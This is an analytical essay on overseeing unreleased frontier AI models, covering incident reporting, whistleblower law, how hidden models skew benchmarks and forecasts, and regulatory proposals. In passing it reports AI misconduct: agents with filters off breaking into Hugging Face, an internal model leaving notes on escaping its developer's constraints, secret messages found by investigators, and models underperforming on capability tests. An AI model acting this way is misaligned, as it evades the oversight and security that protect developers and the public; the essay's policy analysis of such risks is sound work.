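OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes its proposal, which would require companies to monitor models in training or evaluation for signs that they could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential data. The proposal closely matches the Hugging Face breach but would probably miss the GitHub posting, in which the model exposed its own developer's results. It also does not mention a requirement to report what the monitoring finds.

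Arnold and Llerena would go further and have companies report events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or reveal security failures, even if nobody has been harmed. To limit the burden, companies could file most reports periodically, and in an emergency they could send a brief notice first and the details later.

Senator Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong but that the work isn't finished. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true for incidents, because the annual updates that the state's Department of Technology must recommend from 2027 cover the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident". The legislature can still change that definition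 by passing another law.

The federal FRONTIER bill could also displace the state rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, objects that the bill's ban on state transparency duties would survive even if a court struck down its own.

In the meantime, the legislators who wrote the three state laws asked the leading companies on 4 September to negotiate a voluntary safety pact, with outside bodies checking compliance, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach. The investigation could reveal far more than the short statement that SB 53 would have required.

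### Who may speak, and to whom

An employee can tell officials about an internal model that its developer hasn't reported, but the law protects only some employees and some kinds of information. SB 53's special protection covers people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That probably includes safety researchers, but an engineer who comes across a problem in other work may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

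Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. These recipients don't include the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't protect an employee for telling officials merely that they badly underestimate an internal model.

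Within those limits, the protection is fairly strong. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to the employee who complained, and share each quarter's complaints with directors, except any director accused in them.

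Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the Illinois law protects employees too. An earlier Illinois General Assembly text of the bill follows California's wording and adds Illinois's emergency agency to the list of permitted recipients. But that text creates no private right to sue, so an employee who suffered retaliation would have to sue under another law, such as the state's Whistleblower Act.

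New York dropped its planned whistleblower protections from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Employees there can still use the state's general labour law, which protects them when they report illegal or dangerous conduct to a supervisor or public body.

The EU has the broadest scheme. Its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and in limited circumstances people who go public, for instance if the authorities fail to act. But it only protects reports about breaches of EU law. If the Act doesn't cover a model used only in California, running that model may not breach EU law. An engineer in San Francisco would also struggle to enforce a European right against an American employer.

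Confidentiality agreements still cover most of what outsiders would like to know. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to block the disclosures it protects. It doesn't release employees from agreements to keep a model's test scores, size or release date confidential, and it doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or external evaluators. Two of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators. SB 53 would help someone in that position little unless they had also made a protected report. Anthropic's staff can talk freely to METR's team only because the company allows it.

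### What leaks can establish

Some insiders speak publicly under their own names. Arnold and Llerena credit employees of OpenAI and its competitors with asking many of the most useful questions about the July breach. Others talk to reporters anonymously, usually because they could lose their jobs.

Leaks are most useful when they concern an event that left traces elsewhere. The hijacking of a German website has a place and an approximate date, and the site's owner can confirm or deny it. A report about a company's internal behaviour is harder to check. According to Transformer, Reuters reported that an internal OpenAI model had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. The secret messages that investigators found in August make this account more believable but don't confirm it.

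Leaks about a model's capabilities can be almost impossible to verify. The employees behind Axios' November report called the unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, but outsiders have no named model, test score or date with which to check the claim. If many of the report's more than two dozen sources attended the same meetings or saw the same few test results, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

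Repetition can make a leak look better supported than it is. IBTimes UK and unwire.hk both retold the Axios story, one with reactions from politicians and commentators and the other with details of OpenAI's September pause. Neither added an independent source for the claim about capabilities. The reactions may still lead to better evidence. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Testimony under oath would at least attach names to the claims and let legislators ask what the employees had compared.

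Even a prompt and honest incident report would reveal little about what a model can do. Outsiders learned from the July breach that OpenAI had a model stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol and that many agents running together, with their safety filters off, could break into another company. They did not learn how good the stronger model was at biology or AI research, or how much of the break-in it could have managed alone. In the GitHub case, outsiders knew about the model's mathematical ability two months before they heard about its misbehaviour, because OpenAI had chosen to advertise that ability. If an equally capable model followed its instructions and its developer kept quiet about it, there would be no incident to report, and employees would have much less reason to risk their jobs by speaking out.

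## How hidden models distort public measurements and forecasts

Without an incident or a leak, outsiders can only measure the models on sale and extend the trend. The error in that estimate depends on which models enter the public record and what date is recorded for each.

### When a model enters the public record

The research group Epoch AI combines results from 59 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reports scores for 264 models. According to Epoch AI, the method comes from educational testing, which uses it to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

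Epoch AI's index uses results from Epoch's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch acknowledges that developers may report only their best scores, and it uses its own tests and the leaderboards to correct for this. It can't do so for a model that only the developer can run. An unreleased model enters the index only if its developer publishes scores or gives testers early access. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview, which Epoch tested before release, according to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*.

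Epoch AI also dates models by their release. Its table lists OpenAI's o3 under 16 April 2025, although OpenAI had announced the model, with test results, on 20 December 2024.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how the original study combined three sets of tasks, from single steps lasting a few seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours, and plotted models released over six years. METR sometimes gets access to a model before its public release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) covers its evaluation of GPT-5 before deployment, and METR added Mythos Preview to its chart a month before the public could use a model of that class. The chart can therefore include models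 slightly ahead of the public frontier, but only those that a developer has chosen to share.

Individual benchmarks vary more, depending on whether their questions are public. A developer can run a public test on an internal model and announce the score the same day, but when the questions are secret, the benchmark's owner usually needs access to the model.

Some models never appear in the public record. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra. A plot of the Astra releases would go straight from 6 to 6.2.

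### What a constant lead hides

If the private frontier rises by g points a month and the public always sees it L months late, the public series runs parallel to the private one, g × L points below it. Epoch's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, so a six-month delay would put the public series 14 × 6/12 = 7 points below the private one. This gap is calculated from an assumed delay, not measured.

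Time horizons grow by doubling, so a lead in months multiplies the horizon. If horizons double every D months and internal models are L months ahead of public ones, the longest internal horizon is 2^(L/D) times the longest public one. With a doubling time of four months and a six-month lead, the factor is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. A public record of 10 hours would then mean that some internal model could handle tasks of about 28 hours.

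| Constant lead | Hidden on Epoch's index, at 14 points a year | Hidden in time horizons, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 points | factor of 1.2 |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | factor of 1.7 |
| 6 months | 7 points | factor of 2.8 |
| 9 months | 10.5 points | factor of 4.8 |

The general leads of hidden models over public ones documented in 2026 were one to three months, which on Epoch's index is a gap about as large as the uncertainty in a single model's score. Epoch's 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for OpenAI's o1 (140.9 to 143.7) and nearly five points wide for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

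The o3 case allows a rough check. OpenAI announced o3 three days after Epoch's date for o1, and released it 117 days after announcing it. At 14 points a year, that delay should hide about 4.5 points of progress, and o3 scored 4.4 points above o1. The match is partly luck, because both scores are uncertain. The o3 that OpenAI released also differed from the one it had announced.

foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues that policymakers should care more about the slope of METR's curve than about whether the latest model's horizon is 12 or 16 hours. If the lead is constant, this is good advice. The public slope is right, and the only correction needed is to move every date on the trend forward by L months. A constant lead does delay the news of a change in pace, though. If progress doubled in speed tomorrow, a public series with a three-month lead would continue at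 the old rate until the first faster models went on sale.

### When the lead grows or collapses

The slope itself is wrong when the lead changes. Suppose the lead grows from three months to nine within a year. In January the public sees the frontier as it stood the previous October, and the next January it sees the frontier as it stood in April. Over that year, the public series shows only six months of progress, or 7 points instead of 14. The public rate is the true rate multiplied by one minus the lead's growth divided by the time elapsed, here 1 − 6/12, or a half.

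The error reverses when a developer releases a model it has been holding back. If the lead falls from nine months to three in one month, the public series records seven months of progress in that month. Epoch's frontier would jump by about 8 points instead of the usual 1.2, and time horizons would more than triple. Someone who extended that month's rate would predict explosive progress, even though progress inside the company had not sped up.

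This problem arose with Mythos. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, benjamintodd noted that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. He thought this might be the start of an acceleration, but Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large and unrepeatable increase in training compute might explain it. A shrinking lead of internal models over public ones would look much the same. Waiting would help tell these apart, because the later slope will change only if the acceleration is real.

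METR's autumn study of Anthropic was the first test to use internal data. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the company's recent progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR estimated 1.9 times and, according to Infobae, attributed the difference to its inclusion of newer, unreleased models. As Mowshowitz observes, someone with only the public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. With the internal models included, that argument became very hard to sustain.

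The correction from 1.7 to 1.9 is modest and well inside METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods and fell to 1.4 when it included every developer's models. METR suggested that the figure fell either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The scores came from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the AECI, which relies on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. hugobowne warns that the two scales aren't directly comparable, so nobody can simply add Anthropic's hidden models to Epoch's public chart.

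### If only students are on sale

If a developer sells only students distilled from an unreleased teacher model, the public score equals the teacher's current score minus whatever the student failed to learn and any progress the teacher has made since generating the training data.

If the loss in distillation stays constant, the public trend still has the right slope. But companies are working to improve distillation. Suppose, hypothetically, that the teacher gains 14 points in a year while the loss shrinks from 10 points to 6. The public frontier then rises by 18 points, 4 more than the real one. If the teacher stopped improving, the same better distillation would still produce a 4-point rise, and outsiders would mistake it for progress at the real frontier. The public trend could also understate progress if teachers become so much larger that small students can't keep up.

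Tuning a model for customers can also reduce its capability. OpenAI's o3 lost some of its ability when the company adapted it for chat, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which relays a report in The Information. The public version did worse on the ARC-AGI puzzle test than the internal model had.

The choice of tasks matters more than the average loss. Epoch's method summarizes each model's capability as a single number, which works well as long as models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If a seller taught its student models programming but not chemistry, that pattern would break, and a student's index score would depend on how many of the 59 benchmarks involved code. For example, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. If OpenAI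 sold only Sol, that score would not reveal Astra's lead in other fields.

### What forecasters are asked to predict

A forecast about advanced AI can refer to the date a system first exists, the date its developer announces it, or the date customers can use it. The lead is the time between when the system first exists and when customers can use it.

Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and has a similar question about a "weakly general" system. Both questions depend on when a system is announced. A public demonstration can settle the weaker question, as can a credible statement from the developer that an existing system would pass the listed tests. A developer could therefore settle it without selling anything, but a system the developer never mentioned would not count.

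For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, for the date by which most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Few panelists would agree on the strength of a model they had never seen, so in practice the question is closer to when such a model will be announced or released than to when it will first exist.

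The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when certain AIs will first exist inside companies, such as one that could do the work of a leading developer's entire coding staff, whether or not they are released. In the scenario, the fictional developer keeps one of its best models from the public. But the group also relies on METR's time horizons, which cover almost only released models. If forecasters use those models' release dates to predict an internal event, their forecast will be late by the time between a model's internal completion and its release, unless they subtract that gap.

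A three-month lead matters more when the event is closer. The institute's median expert forecast was 2050, assuming the event happens this century, so three months is about 1% of the time remaining. In late July 2026 the Metaculus forecast for the weaker question was August 2028, which makes three months about an eighth of the wait. Three months is half the horizon for someone trying to judge what AI will do next spring.

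Forecasters can avoid the release lag by using internal data when companies publish it. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that Claude leads. He projected that Claude would lead most of it by the middle of 2027 and that the research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But the figures are the company's own, and a straight extrapolation from a few months of data deserves little confidence.

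There is some evidence that people who knew more than almost anyone outside the AI companies underestimated the rate of progress. METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If the comparison is fair, the true figure was probably well above his range, though METR's 1.4 for all developers together is close to it. Public data had at least partly shown the rate of progress, so hidden models can explain only some of the error.

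### Why the public may not be far behind

Developers announce a good deal about models they don't sell. OpenAI published mathematical results from its internal model, and Anthropic disclosed Model 2 and its scores. Forecasters can add such results to the public trend by hand, even if Epoch can't put them in the index.

Announced results can also push estimates too high. Someone who took o3's December scores as the new public frontier would have expected more than customers got in April. Reports of huge internal gains need similar caution. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's speedup doesn't carry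 over to a whole company.

Outsiders who assume that a developer is hiding a much more capable model are sometimes wrong, as they would have been about OpenAI in spring 2025. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had built an internal model called Orion as a major successor to GPT-4o, but found the gains disappointing and released it as GPT-4.5. Sources cited by The Decoder said that as late as June 2025, no model in development at OpenAI was good enough to be called GPT-5.

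A company's public report can also understate how much AI is speeding up its research. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Although the numbers are close, a reader would interpret "not yet 2" and "roughly 2" quite differently.

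Developers can control what they say more easily than they can hide the chips, buildings and electricity that a large training run needs. Outsiders can follow these through satellite images, planning documents and company accounts. By a rough calculation, a site drawing one gigawatt could run about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. At 40% of their rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, the chips would perform around 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP a day, so a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about three weeks.

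Training a frontier model in the usual way takes a great deal of hardware, even in secret, so outsiders can make a reasonable list of who could have a hidden one. They can't easily determine who does, because from outside a data center, three weeks of training look much like three weeks of serving customers. Spending data may not help either, since a company's accounts may give a total for computing without the share spent on a model it never sold.

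METR's findings at Anthropic make these traces even less useful. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of the current speedup came from the use of AI in research. Anyone watching Anthropic's power consumption would not have seen that progress had doubled. Computing capacity is better evidence of how large a hidden model could be than of how good it is.

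### OpenAI's perplexity scores

OpenAI's November essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, is the most direct attempt so far to put internal and released models on one published scale. The scale is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a test text. Lower is better, and 0 would mean perfect prediction.

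OpenAI used its internal codebase as the test text. The last column below is calculated from the scores, assuming natural logarithms, and shows the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct token.

| Model or milestone | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
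| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects the next new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The Microsoft figure comes from its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes him as placing the model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If he is right, the step from Sol's base model to the mathematics model was about three-quarters the size of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That would suggest a large hidden advantage, but the comparison between the two steps is less reliable if the chart doesn't correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. The change came with GPT-4o, after both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and thezvi mentions a concern that no correction was made.

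The chart shows a steep acceleration in 2026. thezvi points to a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, then a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. Outsiders had anonymous claims of such a gap, and now they have a company's own measurement of part of it. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. METR guesses that AI played a much larger role at Anthropic. The two companies may really differ, or they may be dividing credit differently.

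Perplexity alone would have been a poor guide to recent progress. By thezvi's reading of the chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being almost three years apart. Yet during that period, Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures pretraining and misses most of what happens later. Pachocki acknowledges this, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller gains in perplexity should correspond to larger gains in ability, so a flattening curve could be mistaken for a slowdown.

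Other objections concern the measurement. Toby Ord, who studies trends in AI progress, worries that the curve's shape is an artifact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Microsoft could report a comparable number only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Suleyman suggests that other labs may need to measure prediction per byte of text instead, on a shared dataset.

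Even so, the scores are useful for tracking one company over time. If OpenAI keeps publishing them for internal models, outsiders could see whether the gap between its best model and its best product is growing, without waiting for a release. Anthropic had published nothing similar when thezvi wrote. He thinks securities law may be the reason, since the company had recently gone public and was in a quiet period lasting until 14 December. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report contains equivalent figures for Anthropic's models, though Calvin has no inside information.

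### What governments know that the public does not

Officials hear about some models before the public does. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit a release in June, the British AI Security Institute tested Astra before it went on sale, and the European Commission can demand documents from any provider the AI Act covers. Most of this oversight concerns models that companies are preparing to release to customers. The better-informed governments are probably a few weeks ahead of everyone else on those models, and they may know much more about dangerous abilities, such as hacking, that companies remove from public versions.

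Governments have less of an information advantage when models stay inside their developer. California's summaries need not include any test scores, and a European notification may give little beyond a compute estimate. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, that policymakers and other outsiders struggle to get a strong sense of how fast progress is accelerating because most of the research happens inside the labs. This suggests that Anthropic does not regularly brief governments on the rate.

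METR's full report on Anthropic ran to about 100 pages before redactions. Mowshowitz urged Congress to obtain it, by subpoena if necessary, which suggests that legislators had not seen it. Intelligence agencies may know more through undisclosed channels, but outsiders can't judge how much. Ordinary regulators have less access. A California official who has a three-month-old summary and this week's benchmark scores would probably do better to start from the benchmarks and add a month or two of progress.

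## Proposals for bringing unreleased models under oversight

To give that official better information, lawmakers would have to decide which event requires a developer to report on an internal model and what the report must contain. Researchers and think tanks have proposed at least five kinds of event. The hypothetical teacher model from the distillation example can serve as a test case for them. Its developer trained it with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, keeps it internal and sells two student models that learned from its answers.

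### Counting compute

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP already covers this teacher model. Only the developer can count the operations exactly, but an official with access to the training logs could check the total.

Deciding what to count toward the threshold is harder. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, lists questions that a legal definition would have to answer. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning while people use it, does all of that use count as training? Each question has several reasonable answers. Different states might choose different ones, and a company near the threshold will prefer whichever keeps it below.

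Another of their questions applies to the teacher. Suppose the teacher helps to discover a better architecture, and the developer then trains a stronger successor with only 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The successor falls below the threshold, so the company has to report only its second-best model. A law could cover the successor because a covered model helped to design it, but somebody would have to decide how much help is enough. Training compute was already a poor guide to capability in 2024, when OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics while almost certainly using less than 10^26 FLOP.

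The threshold excludes nearly all university research for now, but it will cover more ordinary models as chips get cheaper. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have addressed this by covering only models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million.

Kwon and Casper suggest counting the compute used to run a model instead. The developer could use a new model freely up to a fixed amount of compute and would then have to comply with the rules. They think this would be harder to game than a rule about a model's purpose, and it would limit how much a developer could use a model before securing it properly.

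Suppose the limit were 10^25 FLOP. The teacher uses about 4 × 10^12 FLOP for each token it writes, so it would reach the limit after 2.5 trillion tokens. Writing the 1.75 trillion tokens of training data in the earlier example would use 70% of the allowance. But a thousand agents, each writing 50 tokens a second continuously, would take about nineteen months to reach the limit. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only a few days to do it. A limit low enough to stop a break-in like that would also interrupt safety researchers who test a model on millions of prompts.

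The developer's server logs would show the total. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company could confirm how many hours they ran, though probably not which model ran on them. The easiest way around the limit would be to make a slightly different copy of the teacher and restart the count. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the limit to the combined use of all models from the same training run.

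### Measuring what the model can do

*Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that broadly supports the Trump administration's AI policy, describes an "undisclosed-models loophole" in two American measures of June 2026. Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary government reviews, offers officials up to 30 days with a model before its developer plans to share it with other trusted partners. Officials might therefore never see a model with no planned release. The order also mentions models under development, but it is unclear whether officials get to test them. The export controls on Anthropic reportedly named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but did not mention successors, and by some reports a successor finished training that month.

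The America First Policy Institute proposes covering any system, at any stage of development, that matches or beats the company's own best score on a classified government benchmark. The teacher would be covered as soon as a partly trained version met that threshold. The government maintains the benchmark, so it could verify the result if it had access to the model. The institute suggests three ways to apply the rule: extending the voluntary reviews, requiring companies to give agencies access, or having them send reports, perhaps monthly. In a statement, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI called voluntary reports "insufficient" and asked for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and more visibility into internal use.

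*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on any internal model that poses a higher risk than all the models they have released. The risk could be higher because the model is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. The teacher would need a report because it is more capable than both students. A version of the general student without its refusals could need one too. If a change undermined the developer's earlier argument that a model is safe, the developer would have 14 days to send an update. It would also report every quarter, to cover small changes that had accumulated.

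A developer could game a capability test by training the model to do badly on it, and the model might also underperform without being trained to. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to a simpler way to avoid oversight. If discovering a dangerous ability creates legal duties, a company has a reason not to look for it. A compulsory government benchmark reduces this problem, but only for the abilities it measures. The benchmark under the June order measures hacking, so a teacher model that was brilliant at biology but mediocre at hacking could escape oversight.

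Capability tests can also burden harmless work. A model in training may beat its own previous best every few days. If developers had to report each improvement "immediately", as the institute proposes, they would file many reports about a model nobody was using yet.

### Relying on the model for important work

Kwon and Casper also consider having duties begin when a system does consequential work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. The teacher qualifies because the developer's products depend on its answers. This trigger tracks risk more closely than one based on compute, since a model that writes training data can do more damage than a larger one that sits unused. It also applies whether or not the company calls the work research.

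However, regulators would depend on the company's own account of how it uses the model, as Kwon and Casper acknowledge. The developer could describe months of daily use as a pilot. It could also have an engineer approve each batch of the teacher's answers without reading them, then claim that a person did the consequential work. An evaluator who could see usage logs and permissions would have a good chance of spotting either tactic.

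The rule about reduced safeguards would be awkward for safety researchers, who often need models that don't refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues list safety research and model evaluation among their privileged tasks, so a duty based on that list would apply to a small safety team as well as to the engineers building the next product. A light reporting duty might be tolerable for such a team, but having to get approval first would not be.

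### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers rather than to individual models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. If the teacher model's developer spends that much, it would have duties before it started training the teacher. A rich laboratory with no product, which California's revenue test can miss, would also have duties if it met the spending threshold. The America First Policy Institute names Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, as a developer whose work the government can't see because it has never released a model. The proposal would cover Safe Superintelligence if its actual or planned spending exceeded $1 billion.

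Auditors already check companies' spending, and officials without technical training can follow a budget more easily than a training run. A company might divide its research among several subsidiaries to keep each one below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already see through such arrangements in banking and labour law. They count only five to ten firms at the American frontier, so a sudden reorganisation would be easy to notice. A company might find it easier to relabel some AI research as ordinary product engineering.

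A spending test exempts universities and start-ups, but it covers harmless projects inside large companies. It would also miss a small firm that acquired a dangerous ability without spending much. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for a world with many such firms.

The spending test determines which companies have to report, but the law must also specify what they disclose. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies regularly disclose any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models they train, store or use. This avoids having to define a "new" model, though someone still has to define "major". Combining the spending test with Delaney and colleagues' comparison seems to be the best of these designs. The law would cover a few companies, and each would report when it had an internal model riskier than any it sold. The teacher's developer could still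 dispute how risky the teacher was, but it would gain little by arguing about FLOP or the meaning of "research".

### What to disclose, and to whom

Charnock and colleagues favour a short public report, with a fuller version for regulators and trusted evaluators. The company would update it after any significant change in internal use and at least every 90 days. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues propose giving sensitive details only to selected people with clearance, inside the company and in government. They also suggest that the company accept more transparency in return for government help with energy and security.

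The table applies these ideas to the teacher.

| What the developer discloses | To the public | To a regulator in confidence | To an evaluator on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the teacher exists | Outsiders know what to ask about, but so do rivals | Officials can request documents on a specific model | The evaluator can look for models missing from the list |
| Its best test results | Forecasters can add them to the public trend | The report can include hacking and biology | The evaluator can rerun tests and try harder ones |
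| Its internal uses | Broad categories, such as coding | How long agents work alone, and who reviews their changes | The evaluator can compare the report with logs |
| Its safeguards | General methods | Known weaknesses | The evaluator can attack them |
| Its lead over public models | One rough figure | A figure for each field | The evaluator can run the models side by side |

Charnock and colleagues suggest using RE-Bench, which tests AI research, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. The results are less informative than they look, because both benchmarks are hard to run reliably and the best models may be approaching the maximum scores. A regulator would probably learn more by asking what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, because a model that can alter the next model's training data without anyone checking its work is worrying whatever its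 score.

Some information about safeguards is safe to publish. Charnock and colleagues distinguish general methods for shaping a model's behaviour, which reveal few weaknesses, from the specific monitors that catch violations. Delaney and colleagues would describe measures against malicious employees in a separate confidential annex, because the description could help such an employee. They also warn developers that a misbehaving AI system might read the published report.

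The teacher's lead over public models is the most useful item for correcting a forecast. Charnock and colleagues make it one of their four priorities because they think it offers a large benefit for little burden. A company can give the lead in months or in points on an index without revealing how it built the model. It should compare the teacher with the best rival product as well as with its own students, since a teacher far ahead of its students might only match a model a competitor already sells. A single overall figure could also hide a large lead in one dangerous field.

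Officials would still need a way to check the answers. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written report can later be used against them. That seems optimistic for a model that may stay hidden permanently. Delaney and colleagues would require each report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and to explain any missing evidence, which would at least make a thin report easier to recognise.

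Their standard for acceptable risk is more doubtful. They ask whether using a model internally adds meaningfully to the risk from AI systems that are already public. As companies release more dangerous products, the teacher would look safer by comparison even if it had not improved. Charnock and colleagues similarly warn that a developer could excuse its own weak controls by pointing to a competitor's.

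### Nuclear inspectors, drug trials and banks

In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney want AI companies to learn from security practices in nuclear and biological research, and they want the American government to expand its evaluations of internal models. At American nuclear plants, the regulator's on-site inspectors can see monitoring data in real time. Each plant also needs its own operating licence, and its operators need formal training.

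Nuclear oversight shows that a government can keep inspectors inside a private business for years without publishing its secrets. But a nuclear inspector has a fixed plant to inspect and well-understood limits on temperature and pressure. An inspector of the teacher model would have no equivalent limits for deciding when to shut it down, and engineers might change the model the same day. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat nuclear-style oversight as the most demanding option a law could require.

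Drug companies must file trial plans before they give a new drug to people, but most of the earlier laboratory work needs no such filing. For the teacher, the closest equivalent to a first human trial might be getting access to the internet or to the systems that train other models. Requiring a filing at that point would exempt earlier experiments. The comparison weakens after that, because a drug keeps the same formula throughout a trial, while an internal model can become more dangerous overnight if its developer gives it a new tool or turns off a monitor.

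The drug regulator also has leverage because a company can't sell a drug without approval, but the teacher's developer isn't asking to sell the teacher. Kwon and Casper suggest blocking a company's outside releases until its internal models comply, which would hurt this developer because it sells the students. They also mention fines scaled to revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. A bipartisan American bill in the summer of 2026 went further by raising the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' post *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

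Banking is a better comparison for an internal model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, which is why much financial regulation applies to the firm. Bank supervisors also receive a lot of information that customers never see. But they have agreed measures of capital and losses, and AI has no measures as settled.

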